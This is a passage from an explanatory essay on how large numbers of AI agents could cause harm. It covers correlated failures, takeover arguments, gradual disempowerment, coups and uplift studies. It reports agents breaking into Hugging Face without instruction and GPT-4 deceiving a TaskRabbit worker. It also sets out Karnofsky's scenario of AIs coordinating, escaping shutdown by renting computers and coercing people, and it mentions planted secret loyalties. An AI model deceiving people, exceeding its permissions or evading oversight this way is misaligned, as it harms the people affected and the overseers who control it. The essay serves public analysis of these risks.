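- Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as some earlier estimates did, gives only about 100,000.

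Epoch AI combined the first two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 400,000 and 300 million. This estimate covers only tasks the model could already do. Token counts can also mislead, because agents use so many tokens rereading text. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reported that by August 2026, agents were using about five times as many tokens as people on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were text the models had already processed.

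The newest industry-wide estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), uses projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need to work out how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. These chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on today's best models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents don't sleep or take weekends off, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

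These numbers are close to Karnofsky's, and they come almost ten years before 2036. But Karnofsky's copies all belonged to one developer and could do any remote job, while these agents would run different models for thousands of competing owners and cannot yet replace a person in most jobs. Li and Bye also warn that data centres may open late and that demand may be too low for so many agents. If there is enough demand and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, 33 million agents would do about $12 billion of damage a year and 171 million would do $62 billion, about three times the FBI's total.

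Developers can also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Together, the copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people, all under one company's control.

Developers already use thousands of agents on a single problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 of its agents had found the solution in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time.

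Mathematics suits this approach because thousands of agents can try different ideas and a computer can check whether a proof is right. Other work is harder to divide. According to Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress could be limited by how well people can split up their work and put the results back together. The same limit would apply to harmful projects. A million agents can easily send a million scam messages, but they could not run an experiment a million times faster if each step had to wait for the one before it.

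### Correlated failure

Copies of a model share its faults, so many copies are far more likely to fail together, although the average number of failures does not change.

Suppose a hospital group uses 1,000 agents to check prescriptions, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, so that an average of ten fail per day. If they fail independently, as people with different training and habits mostly do, roughly ten fail nearly every day. Now suppose that all the failures come from one shared fault, which an unusual input triggers on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten, but all 1,000 agents fail on that day and none fail on the other 99.

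| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of a day with more than 30 failures | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day | 1 in 10^2000 | 1 in 100 |

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If each of *n* agents fails with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together), the variance in the number of failures is

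*n p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*]

The last bracket shows why the number of agents matters. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, it is about 101, so the typical swing around the average (the square root of the variance) is about ten times as large as for independent agents. With a million agents, a correlation of just 0.001 makes the swing about 32 times as large.

The swings matter because hospitals, banks and power companies can handle only a limited number of failures at once. Suppose staff can catch and correct up to 50 failed checks a day before they harm anyone. If the agents fail independently, staff correct every failure. With the shared fault, 950 failures get past them on each of three or four days a year. The total number of failures is the same, but the shared fault causes much more harm, which appears in the harm formula as a larger share not stopped in time.

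A shared fault is also easy to miss. A hospital group that tested the agents for 50 days would have about a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and might well conclude that the agents were safer than its staff.

Ordinary software already fails in many places at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines and hospitals around the world had to cancel flights and appointments. People sometimes fail together too, as when depositors all rush to withdraw their money or doctors all follow the same mistaken guideline. A developer who finds a shared fault can correct every copy at once, whereas a hospital has to retrain its staff one by one. AI differs mainly because so few companies supply the leading models that a single fault could reach hospitals, banks and government offices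 on the same day.

### Would copies work together?

The argument so far assumes only that many agents work fast and share some faults. It becomes much more alarming if agents also work together against people, which requires misalignment unless a person directs them to do it.

Human plots often fail because someone backs out or talks. If each of 100 people has a 90% chance of going along with a plot and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is about one in 38,000. If 100 copies of a model each have the same 90% chance but always make the same decision, the chance that all of them go along is 90%. Copies may also have the same goals, because they come out of the same training, and nobody can bribe one of them with a salary. Each can predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself, and they can exchange long messages in less than a second.

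But copies of a model do not necessarily work toward the same goal. Suppose a model has learned to get the best deal for whoever it represents. If one copy represents the buyer of a house and another represents the seller, the two copies are opponents. Copies also receive different instructions and evidence, so they will not always make the same decision, and even rare exceptions matter when there are many copies. If each of a million copies had a one in 100,000 chance of reporting a plot to its developer, about ten would report it.

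Developers can also use the similarity of copies, since they learn something about all of them by testing one in a staged situation. A copy invited to join a plot cannot easily tell whether the invitation came from another copy or from a developer running a test.

In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky assumed that AIs would coordinate against people and asked only whether they could win. He argued that switching off the servers might not stop them, because they could pay, persuade or threaten people into renting property and computers for them, or could appear to be doing a company's work while using its servers for their own. Keeping the number of AIs small might not help either, because a single escaped copy could rent more computers and multiply.

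Another objection is that the AIs of rival companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replied that this would not help if the AIs sided with one another instead of with their owners, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with people. This is the least convincing part of the essay. Copies of one model might cooperate because they are alike, but models from rival developers have different training and may have different goals. They could still join forces, as human rebels sometimes do, but like those rebels they would have to bargain and trust one another.

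### Dung's four premises

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung set out the argument for an AI takeover in explicit steps, so that critics could say which one they rejected. It has four main premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If people are able to build such AI, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
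4. Misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.

The final premise is that an AI capable of disempowering humanity will succeed if it tries. The conclusion is that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, perhaps by causing its extinction. This is worrying even if each premise is only likely, but all four together are less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 66%. At 70% each the figure is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%.

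Dung supports the first premise with the speed of recent progress and the second with competition, since a company or country that holds back may only let a rival take the lead. Neither premise involves misalignment. The third depends on how difficult alignment is and how many developers would have to get it right. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them would build one.

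However, having more developers also weakens the argument. If one system out of 20 is misaligned, it faces 19 others that are about as capable and are working for people. An AI that could overpower the world of 2026 might be unable to overpower a world full of similar AIs, so the more developers there are, the less likely the first premise is to hold for any one system.

Dung's reason for the fourth premise is that control over people would be useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems or make money can do more with more computers, and has to stop if someone switches it off. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, countries and companies should try to control each other, since they also have conflicting goals and want more resources. Yet they usually trade, because fighting is expensive and the outcome is uncertain. Dung answers that this would be little comfort if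 the AI were a single coordinated agent, strong enough to win and entirely indifferent to people. Dung agrees that the outcome would be hard to predict if the AIs were divided or cared somewhat about people.

That concession makes the fourth premise the weakest. It is plausible for an AI that could win easily and has no concern for people, but much less plausible for the many partly aligned and competing systems that companies are building now.

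### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present mainly because they cannot do without people. People also steer these institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' need for human work matters more, though it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

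In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because businesses need their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, wages disappear and businesses have less reason to make things for people. Companies that keep people in charge will tend to lose out to competitors that don't.

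States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is partly why governments extended schooling and political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes from AI companies. An automated police force would have no officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading a destructive ideology however much it harmed people.

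The obvious remedies can shift the problem from one institution to another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. But citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot compete with AI for land, energy and raw materials, and struggle to meet even basic needs.

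This could happen without any misaligned AI system. Every agent could do exactly what its owner asked, and the harm formula would give a total of zero because no task went wrong. This is systemic harm, and aligning individual systems would not prevent it. It may also be hard to notice. Wiener remarked in 1960 that a difference in time scale causes the same kind of trouble when the person is faster than the process, and gave political history as an example of a process too slow for an individual to take in.

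One objection is that people can live well without working. Retired people live off pensions and property, and the law protects them although employers no longer need them. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because retired people live in countries that still depend on everyone else's work. Norway is a more encouraging example, because its people kept their rights after the country grew rich from oil. But it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work and taxes.

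Another weakness of the argument is its assumption that AI progress continues without a break while people steadily lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this criticism of several such scenarios. People would still have votes and property for much of that time, and could use them to slow AI down or to secure a share of what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to prevent this, and compare them to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public opinion. Many governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking in public places, so people can overcome this kind of influence. But those governments still depended on their citizens for work and taxes, and the response took decades even then.

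## The argument that people remain the limiting factor

A limiting factor is the scarce input that determines how much harm anyone can do. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money and wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the practical skill. People who doubt that AI will overtake humanity as a source of harm think some scarce input will still depend on people however capable AI becomes. They disagree about whether that input is goals, permission to act, physical work or defence. Evidence against one of these arguments often doesn't weaken the others.

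### People supply the goals

The simplest argument is that an AI system does nothing until someone gives it a task, so better AI only means more of what people already want. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this view of AI's effects on society in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect people and organisations to use AI to advance their own interests, and they expect it to amplify existing social problems such as inequality and loss of trust.

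Even if this is right, we can infer little from it about the amount of harm. If 10,000 fraudsters each become ten times as productive, people are still responsible for all of the fraud, but there is ten times as much of it.

The argument is also only partly right, because people who delegate work usually delegate some of the decisions too. A manager who tells an AI agent to cut costs has chosen the goal but not the steps, and competition pushes firms to leave more of the steps to the agent. Suppose two insurers use agents that process a claim for 10 cents, and one of them also pays an employee $30 an hour to spend three minutes approving each claim. That insurer spends $1.60 to process each claim, 16 times as much as its rival, and it will lose business unless the rival's mistakes cost it more than $1.50 a claim.

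Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They think that if a person has to approve every action, either the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins. For example, if one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks 480 a day meets a harmful one about once a month and approves everything else. Hospitals already have this problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings.

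Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see companies audit their agents, monitor them for unusual behaviour, give them access only to what they need and install automatic cut-offs. They expect the market to reward this, because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. In their example of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks. Their counterexample is social media, where companies paid much less attention to safety, partly because it is so hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. Some agent errors can be traced as car crashes can, since a supplier whose records disappear will find out who deleted them. The harm from a million slightly misleading sales conversations would be harder to trace, like the harm from social media.

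The strict claim that all goals come from people is already false, because in 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. The weaker claim that people will intend most of the serious harm that AI does could still be true. Several years in which losses from undirected AI behaviour grew faster than losses from AI-assisted crime would be strong evidence against it.

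### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep becoming more capable, perhaps without limit. They doubt that capability turns into power, meaning the ability to change the world, without people's consent. Before a new AI method makes much difference, someone has to build a product with it, and organisations have to adopt the product and change how they work. Harm comes mostly from AI in use, so each of these steps gives people time to notice problems and respond.

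Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is historical. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. Generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, even though 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

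They also think speed matters less than proponents of the argument from fast machines assume. Few real tasks are like chess, where people lose to computers partly because they think slowly. When a task needs superhuman reactions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people supervise the rest.

The argument that people remain the limiting factor is a good one for hospitals and insurance companies, but it is much weaker for criminals, who don't have to wait for a regulator or retrain a workforce. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a June 2026 essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, agrees that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Its case that misuse is manageable depends on defenders keeping up.

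The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI. This is a large omission because wars and other organised violence caused about 37% of the world's deliberate killings in the earlier count, and armies at war adopt technology quickly. Ukraine, for example, made about 800,000 drones in 2023 and more than 2 million in 2024, most of them steered by people.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the speed of adoption is the thing to watch in civilian life. If hospitals, banks and power companies let agents make important decisions without review within two or three years of the technology becoming available, their account would be in serious doubt. The economy as a whole still fits their account, with American unemployment below 5% and growth about average in mid-2026.

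### Two predictions from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They think people already perform close to the best possible level at many tasks, because the remaining errors come from chance. They therefore predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A critical reply, *ai is not normal technology*, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be.

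This argument is premature for forecasting. The usual human benchmark is the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. On questions from prediction markets, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first identified AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

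*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison between AI and human forecasters. The human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, although controlled trials have found that teams do better. An AI system might also just repeat market prices. When researchers showed those prices to GPT-4.5, an earlier model, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

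The forecasting site Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by running regular contests between ten professionals and the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer lead was far too small to distinguish from chance, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. In the separate Metaculus Cup, which hundreds of people and AI systems entered, AI took first, second and fifth place in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

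AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them, so the prediction still stands. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would even lead us to expect parity if both have reached the limit that chance sets on accuracy. If AI clearly beat a team of superforecasters in a test with new human forecasts and questions about geopolitics, that would refute the prediction.

But AI could make a difference even if it isn't more accurate than people, because it is much faster. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A forecaster who works with an AI company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Someone planning a fraud or a military campaign could therefore ask thousands of questions instead of five. The most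 useful questions would be about what would happen after each possible action, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still behind the best people.

The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had said in advance that low-stakes tests would not count, such as asking people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. Three sets of experiments have since compared AI with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against champion debaters at changing political opinions and against professional fundraisers at raising donations. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans,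 and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had AI and paid human persuaders try to talk quiz takers into wrong answers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the early stage of a romance scam. Participants chatted for a week with an AI and a person, believing that both were people, and then each asked them to install an app.

| Test | Human rivals | Cost to the person persuaded | AI's result | People's result |
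|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Champion debaters | None | Moved opinion by about 13 points out of 100 | About 8 points |
| Donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Professional fundraisers | Up to £1 | Raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat | 7 pence more |
| Wrong quiz answers (Liu and colleagues) | Volunteers paid for success | Lost quiz earnings | 46% followed the bad advice | 35% |
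| Installing an app (Gressel and colleagues) | A human operator | None, but risky in a real scam | 46% agreed | 18% |

No single test meets all the terms of the prediction. The debaters and fundraisers were skilled, but nobody they spoke to could lose more than £1. The quiz takers did lose money by following bad advice, but that advice came from amateurs. The scam study had only 22 participants, so its result depends on about ten people against four. AI still won every time, including when the advice was harmful. The prediction now looks unlikely to hold, though it has not strictly failed.

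Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's advantage came from how much it could write in the time available. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that slowness holds people back in very few tasks. Polite conversation about policy turned out to be one of them, though it hardly seems like a task that depends on speed.

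These experiments are limited evidence of what happens outside the laboratory. Five to ten months later, the shift in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Liu and colleagues found that AI became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Companies can also train their models to refuse. According to El Destape's *El lado oscuro de la IA*, Anthropic responded to the scam study by saying that the study had used a model from early 2025 that is no longer available, and that the newer Claude Opus 5 responds appropriately in 97% of simulated scam conversations. That would stop a casual scammer, but someone who started 1,000 conversations might still get 30 through.

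### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

By September 2026, computer security specialists mostly blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI skipping basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers blamed misalignment and expected worse incidents as agents learned to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) tried to find a middle ground in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*.

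They side mainly with the security specialists. They argue that known security methods would have prevented the break-in and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents, so they want more research on controlling agents, practical tools based on that research, and changes inside companies so that staff use the tools. They would put extra money into control before alignment. They judge a rogue agent by the specific damage it could do, rather than treating it as a catastrophe in itself, and they consider cyberattacks the most urgent threat because agents can carry them out alone.

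In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they gave too little attention to harm during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as computer security.

These corrections weaken the 2025 argument more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They argued then that a system would have to prove itself in low-stakes settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But OpenAI's agents caused damage during a test, when such problems are supposed to be harmless, and the company running the test knew more about the risks than almost any other.

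Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the incidents still support what they call the continuity hypothesis. Agents misbehaved publicly while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is only partly reassuring, because investigators know only about the incidents they found. If agents had misbehaved 50 times and hidden ten cases well, investigators would know only about the 40 clumsy ones. Developers could learn more by staging hidden misbehaviour and measuring how much of it their monitors catch.

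The UN panel, by contrast, worries more about goals that agents acquire in training than about poor security. In *AI #197* (December 4, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he expects strong pressure on people to hand control to AI once it is superintelligent, because every known alternative will look worse in some way. If he is right, people could lose control of AI by giving it up, even if the technology for controlling it works.

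Kapoor and Narayanan's position would be much weaker if an agent got past controls that a company had installed properly, or operated unnoticed for months. It would gain support if companies adopted the controls and incidents became rarer while agents kept improving.

### Physical work

An AI system in a data centre cannot grow a virus, load a truck or replace a burnt-out transformer. It also depends on physical work to keep running. Technicians replace its failed parts, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Power companies supply its electricity, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose power.

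This limit gives the most protection against human extinction and less against a single deadly attack, which needs far less physical work. It gives hardly any protection against fraud or data theft, which need only computers.

AI can also get people to do the work. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said men had paid them to take part in what they thought was a prank for a video show. The plotters needed someone to apply the poison, but that person didn't have to understand the plan. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

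This kind of deception works better for short, simple jobs than for long, skilled ones. A chemist who spends weeks making a nerve agent will probably work out what it is. A planner could divide the job among several firms so that none saw the whole, but each firm is another chance for someone to ask questions. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against biological weapons mainly by checking orders for dangerous materials.

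Robots would remove the need for human hands, but there are still very few of them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, when the world had about 3.6 billion workers, or 770 for each robot. The number of robots grew by about 9% that year. At that rate, there would be as many robots as today's workers in 77 years. If the number doubled every year, it would take less than ten. Most of today's robots also repeat a few movements in one place, so counting them overstates what they can do.

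The physical limit is therefore real for now, and it is the easiest of these arguments to check. It would end if robots could run a data centre and its power supply for months without human help, or make unfamiliar repairs in buildings they had never entered. A sudden rise in robot production would be an earlier warning.

### Attack and defence

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers. A bank can have a thousand agents search its software for flaws and fix them before a thief finds them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters more than training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An email that tricks an employee into giving up a password may look just like an advertisement. They would put the main defences in email filters, secure browsers and better software. By September 2026, though, they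 thought it plausible that more capable agents would shift the balance in computer security towards attackers.

One familiar worry is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so a defender has to stop every attempt. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With 10,000 attempts, success is almost certain, and inexpensive copies of an AI make that many attempts possible. But many attacks have several steps, and the defender needs to stop only one of them. An attack with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, works only about 11% of the time.

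A bigger problem for defenders is that finding a flaw is only half of their job. They also have to install the fix, and an attacker can use the flaw until they do. Suppose attackers and defenders search at random. On average, attackers would find a given flaw *a* times a year and defenders *d* times, and defenders then need *T* years to install a fix. The chance that attackers find the flaw while it is still open is

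1 − [*d* / (*a* + *d*)] × *e*^(−*aT*)

In the table's starting case, each side finds the flaw once a year on average, and a fix takes a tenth of a year, or about 37 days.

| Change | Chance that attackers can use the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Both sides search 10 times faster | 82% |
| Attackers search 10 times faster, defenders 100 times | 67% |
| Both sides search 10 times faster and fixes take 4 days | 55% |

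Giving both sides the same AI helps the attackers if installing fixes takes as long as before. Even if the defenders search for flaws ten times as fast as the attackers, they end up worse off than before either side had the AI. So the speed of ordinary maintenance matters at least as much as the quality of the AI. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix. NotPetya used it again in June.

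Some fixes take far longer. Mowshowitz reported that in early December 2026, US government agencies and eight technology companies called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in breaking codes and computer security. Organisations around the world will have to replace old encryption in an enormous number of devices and programs. In the meantime, it helps if the most capable models are in friendly hands. But AI as Normal Technology estimates that such a lead lasts a few months at most, and recommends using that time to strengthen defences.

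Biology is harder still for defenders. In January 2020 Moderna's scientists finalised the design of their Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Nearly all of those eleven months went into testing and manufacturing, which faster thinking would have shortened only a little. Physical limits also slow an attacker's laboratory work, but once a virus is released it spreads on its own, while defenders still face those limits.

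Defence looks most promising in software that a few companies can update automatically, and least promising against a new disease. Even in software, the argument would be weaker if losses to hackers kept rising after defenders had had the best models for a year or two. It would also be weaker if attackers began using published flaws sooner, unless owners also installed fixes sooner.

### When a few people no longer need the rest

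So far, human involvement has limited harm. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove that limit while leaving people in charge. A ruler who wants to seize absolute power has always needed thousands of others to cooperate, but wouldn't have to persuade them if AI could do their work.

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but the unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers that followed every order would have attacked. Running a dictatorship also takes a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police had about 280,000 staff and informants in 1989, one for every 60 people in the country. AI could read everyone's messages with a tiny fraction of that workforce.

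Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that survived in later models, and the army might then buy those models without knowing about it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, develop weapons and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

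A ruler cannot replace an army with AI until there are enough armed robots, and may face other countries with equally good AI. But surveillance, propaganda and administration are mostly information work. With AI doing that work, a leader already in office could dismiss many of the people most likely to object before replacing any soldiers.

Developers could also restore this limit by training AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as the KGB officers refused theirs. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent checks for secret loyalties and rules against helping with coups. An AI that always obeys its owner may not be safe for everyone else, but one that can refuse orders is harder to control, which armies will dislike, and a mistaken refusal could also be dangerous.

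An AI system's power to kill depends on its abilities and what it can access, whether its goal came from faulty training or from its owner. Suppose ten organisations each control an AI that could kill millions of people. Over a decade, each system has a 1% chance of doing so because of misalignment, and each owner has a 1% chance of ordering it. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is about 18%. Perfect control over the AIs would remove the risk from misalignment but leave about a 10% chance of at least one attack ordered by an owner. Governments ordered killings on this scale in the twentieth century, and most of the soldiers and officials who received the orders obeyed.

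Controlled AI could therefore kill as many people as misaligned AI, though it is probably less likely to cause extinction. Tyrants usually want subjects and have to live on the same planet, while a misaligned AI might have no use for people. In another essay from 2025, Davidson argues that a human takeover might still be worse than an AI takeover, partly because people who seize power tend to be unusually ruthless.

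If human direction makes matters worse in this way, people will remain responsible for most deliberate harm, while the total amount of that harm grows and the worst possible event becomes more severe. Evidence against this prediction would include governments keeping many people in their armies, police and courts with real power to refuse orders, and AI systems reliably refusing to help with a coup even when their own developers asked. A government putting most of its police under the control of AI that answers to a single office would be strong evidence for it.

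Preventing coups can conflict with preventing other misuse. Sharing the most capable AI among many governments, companies and citizens makes it harder for one group to dominate the rest, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access partly for this reason. But wide access also gives dangerous abilities to more people, including the few who would use them to start a pandemic.

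## Controlled tests of what AI can do and how it behaves

The danger of giving many people access to AI depends partly on how much AI adds to what they can already do. Researchers measure this in uplift studies, which compare people who have AI with people who don't. In other experiments, they let an AI agent work alone, or make a harmful shortcut available to see whether the agent takes it.

### People with and without AI

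Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define the uplift ratio as

*U* = performance with AI / performance without AI

Suppose 200 amateurs try to solve a computer security puzzle. Half can search the web, and the other half can also use AI. If 8 people in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the ratio *U* is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite even if only one person succeeds with it, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made something newly possible.

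A high ratio doesn't always mean much extra harm. If AI raises the number of successes per 1,000 attempts from 1 to 5, *U* is 5 but there are only 4 more successes. Raising it from 400 to 800 gives a *U* of only 2 but adds 400 successes. The researchers also decide how many people take part, so they cannot measure whether AI would tempt more people to try.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing AI alone as well. If AI by itself solved the puzzle in 30 of 100 attempts, it did better than the amateurs who used it.

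Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so researchers use safer tasks that need similar skills. In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, they also beat the experts, who had only the internet. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

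Laboratory work gave a very different result. In the summer of 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt, with or without AI, laboratory tasks that resemble part of the process of making a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

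| Trial | Task | Without AI | With AI | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Writing a plan | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems on a computer | Not comparable across sets | Not comparable across sets | 4.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells, the task where AI helped most | 55% | 69% | 1.2 |

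The laboratory trial was large enough to rule out a huge effect but not a moderate one. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in the AI group would have done so, which would have been hard to miss. But the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

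These results fit the case of Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists but could not make its weapons work. AI helped participants a lot with knowledge and planning, but much less with hands-on work. However, the participants used models from mid-2025, and today's models may be better at explaining why an experiment failed. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how capable a model would have to be before it added an unacceptable amount of risk, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support any number.

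In a 2024 computer security study, Meta had 62 staff volunteers attempt a hacking exercise with ordinary tools and then a similar one with its Llama 3 model. The model gave them no statistically significant advantage. The trial was not randomised, and since everyone used AI second, they might have improved through practice. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the company studies in general for small samples and missing control groups. Llama 3 was also far weaker than current models, which can carry out much of an attack without a person.

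### AI working alone

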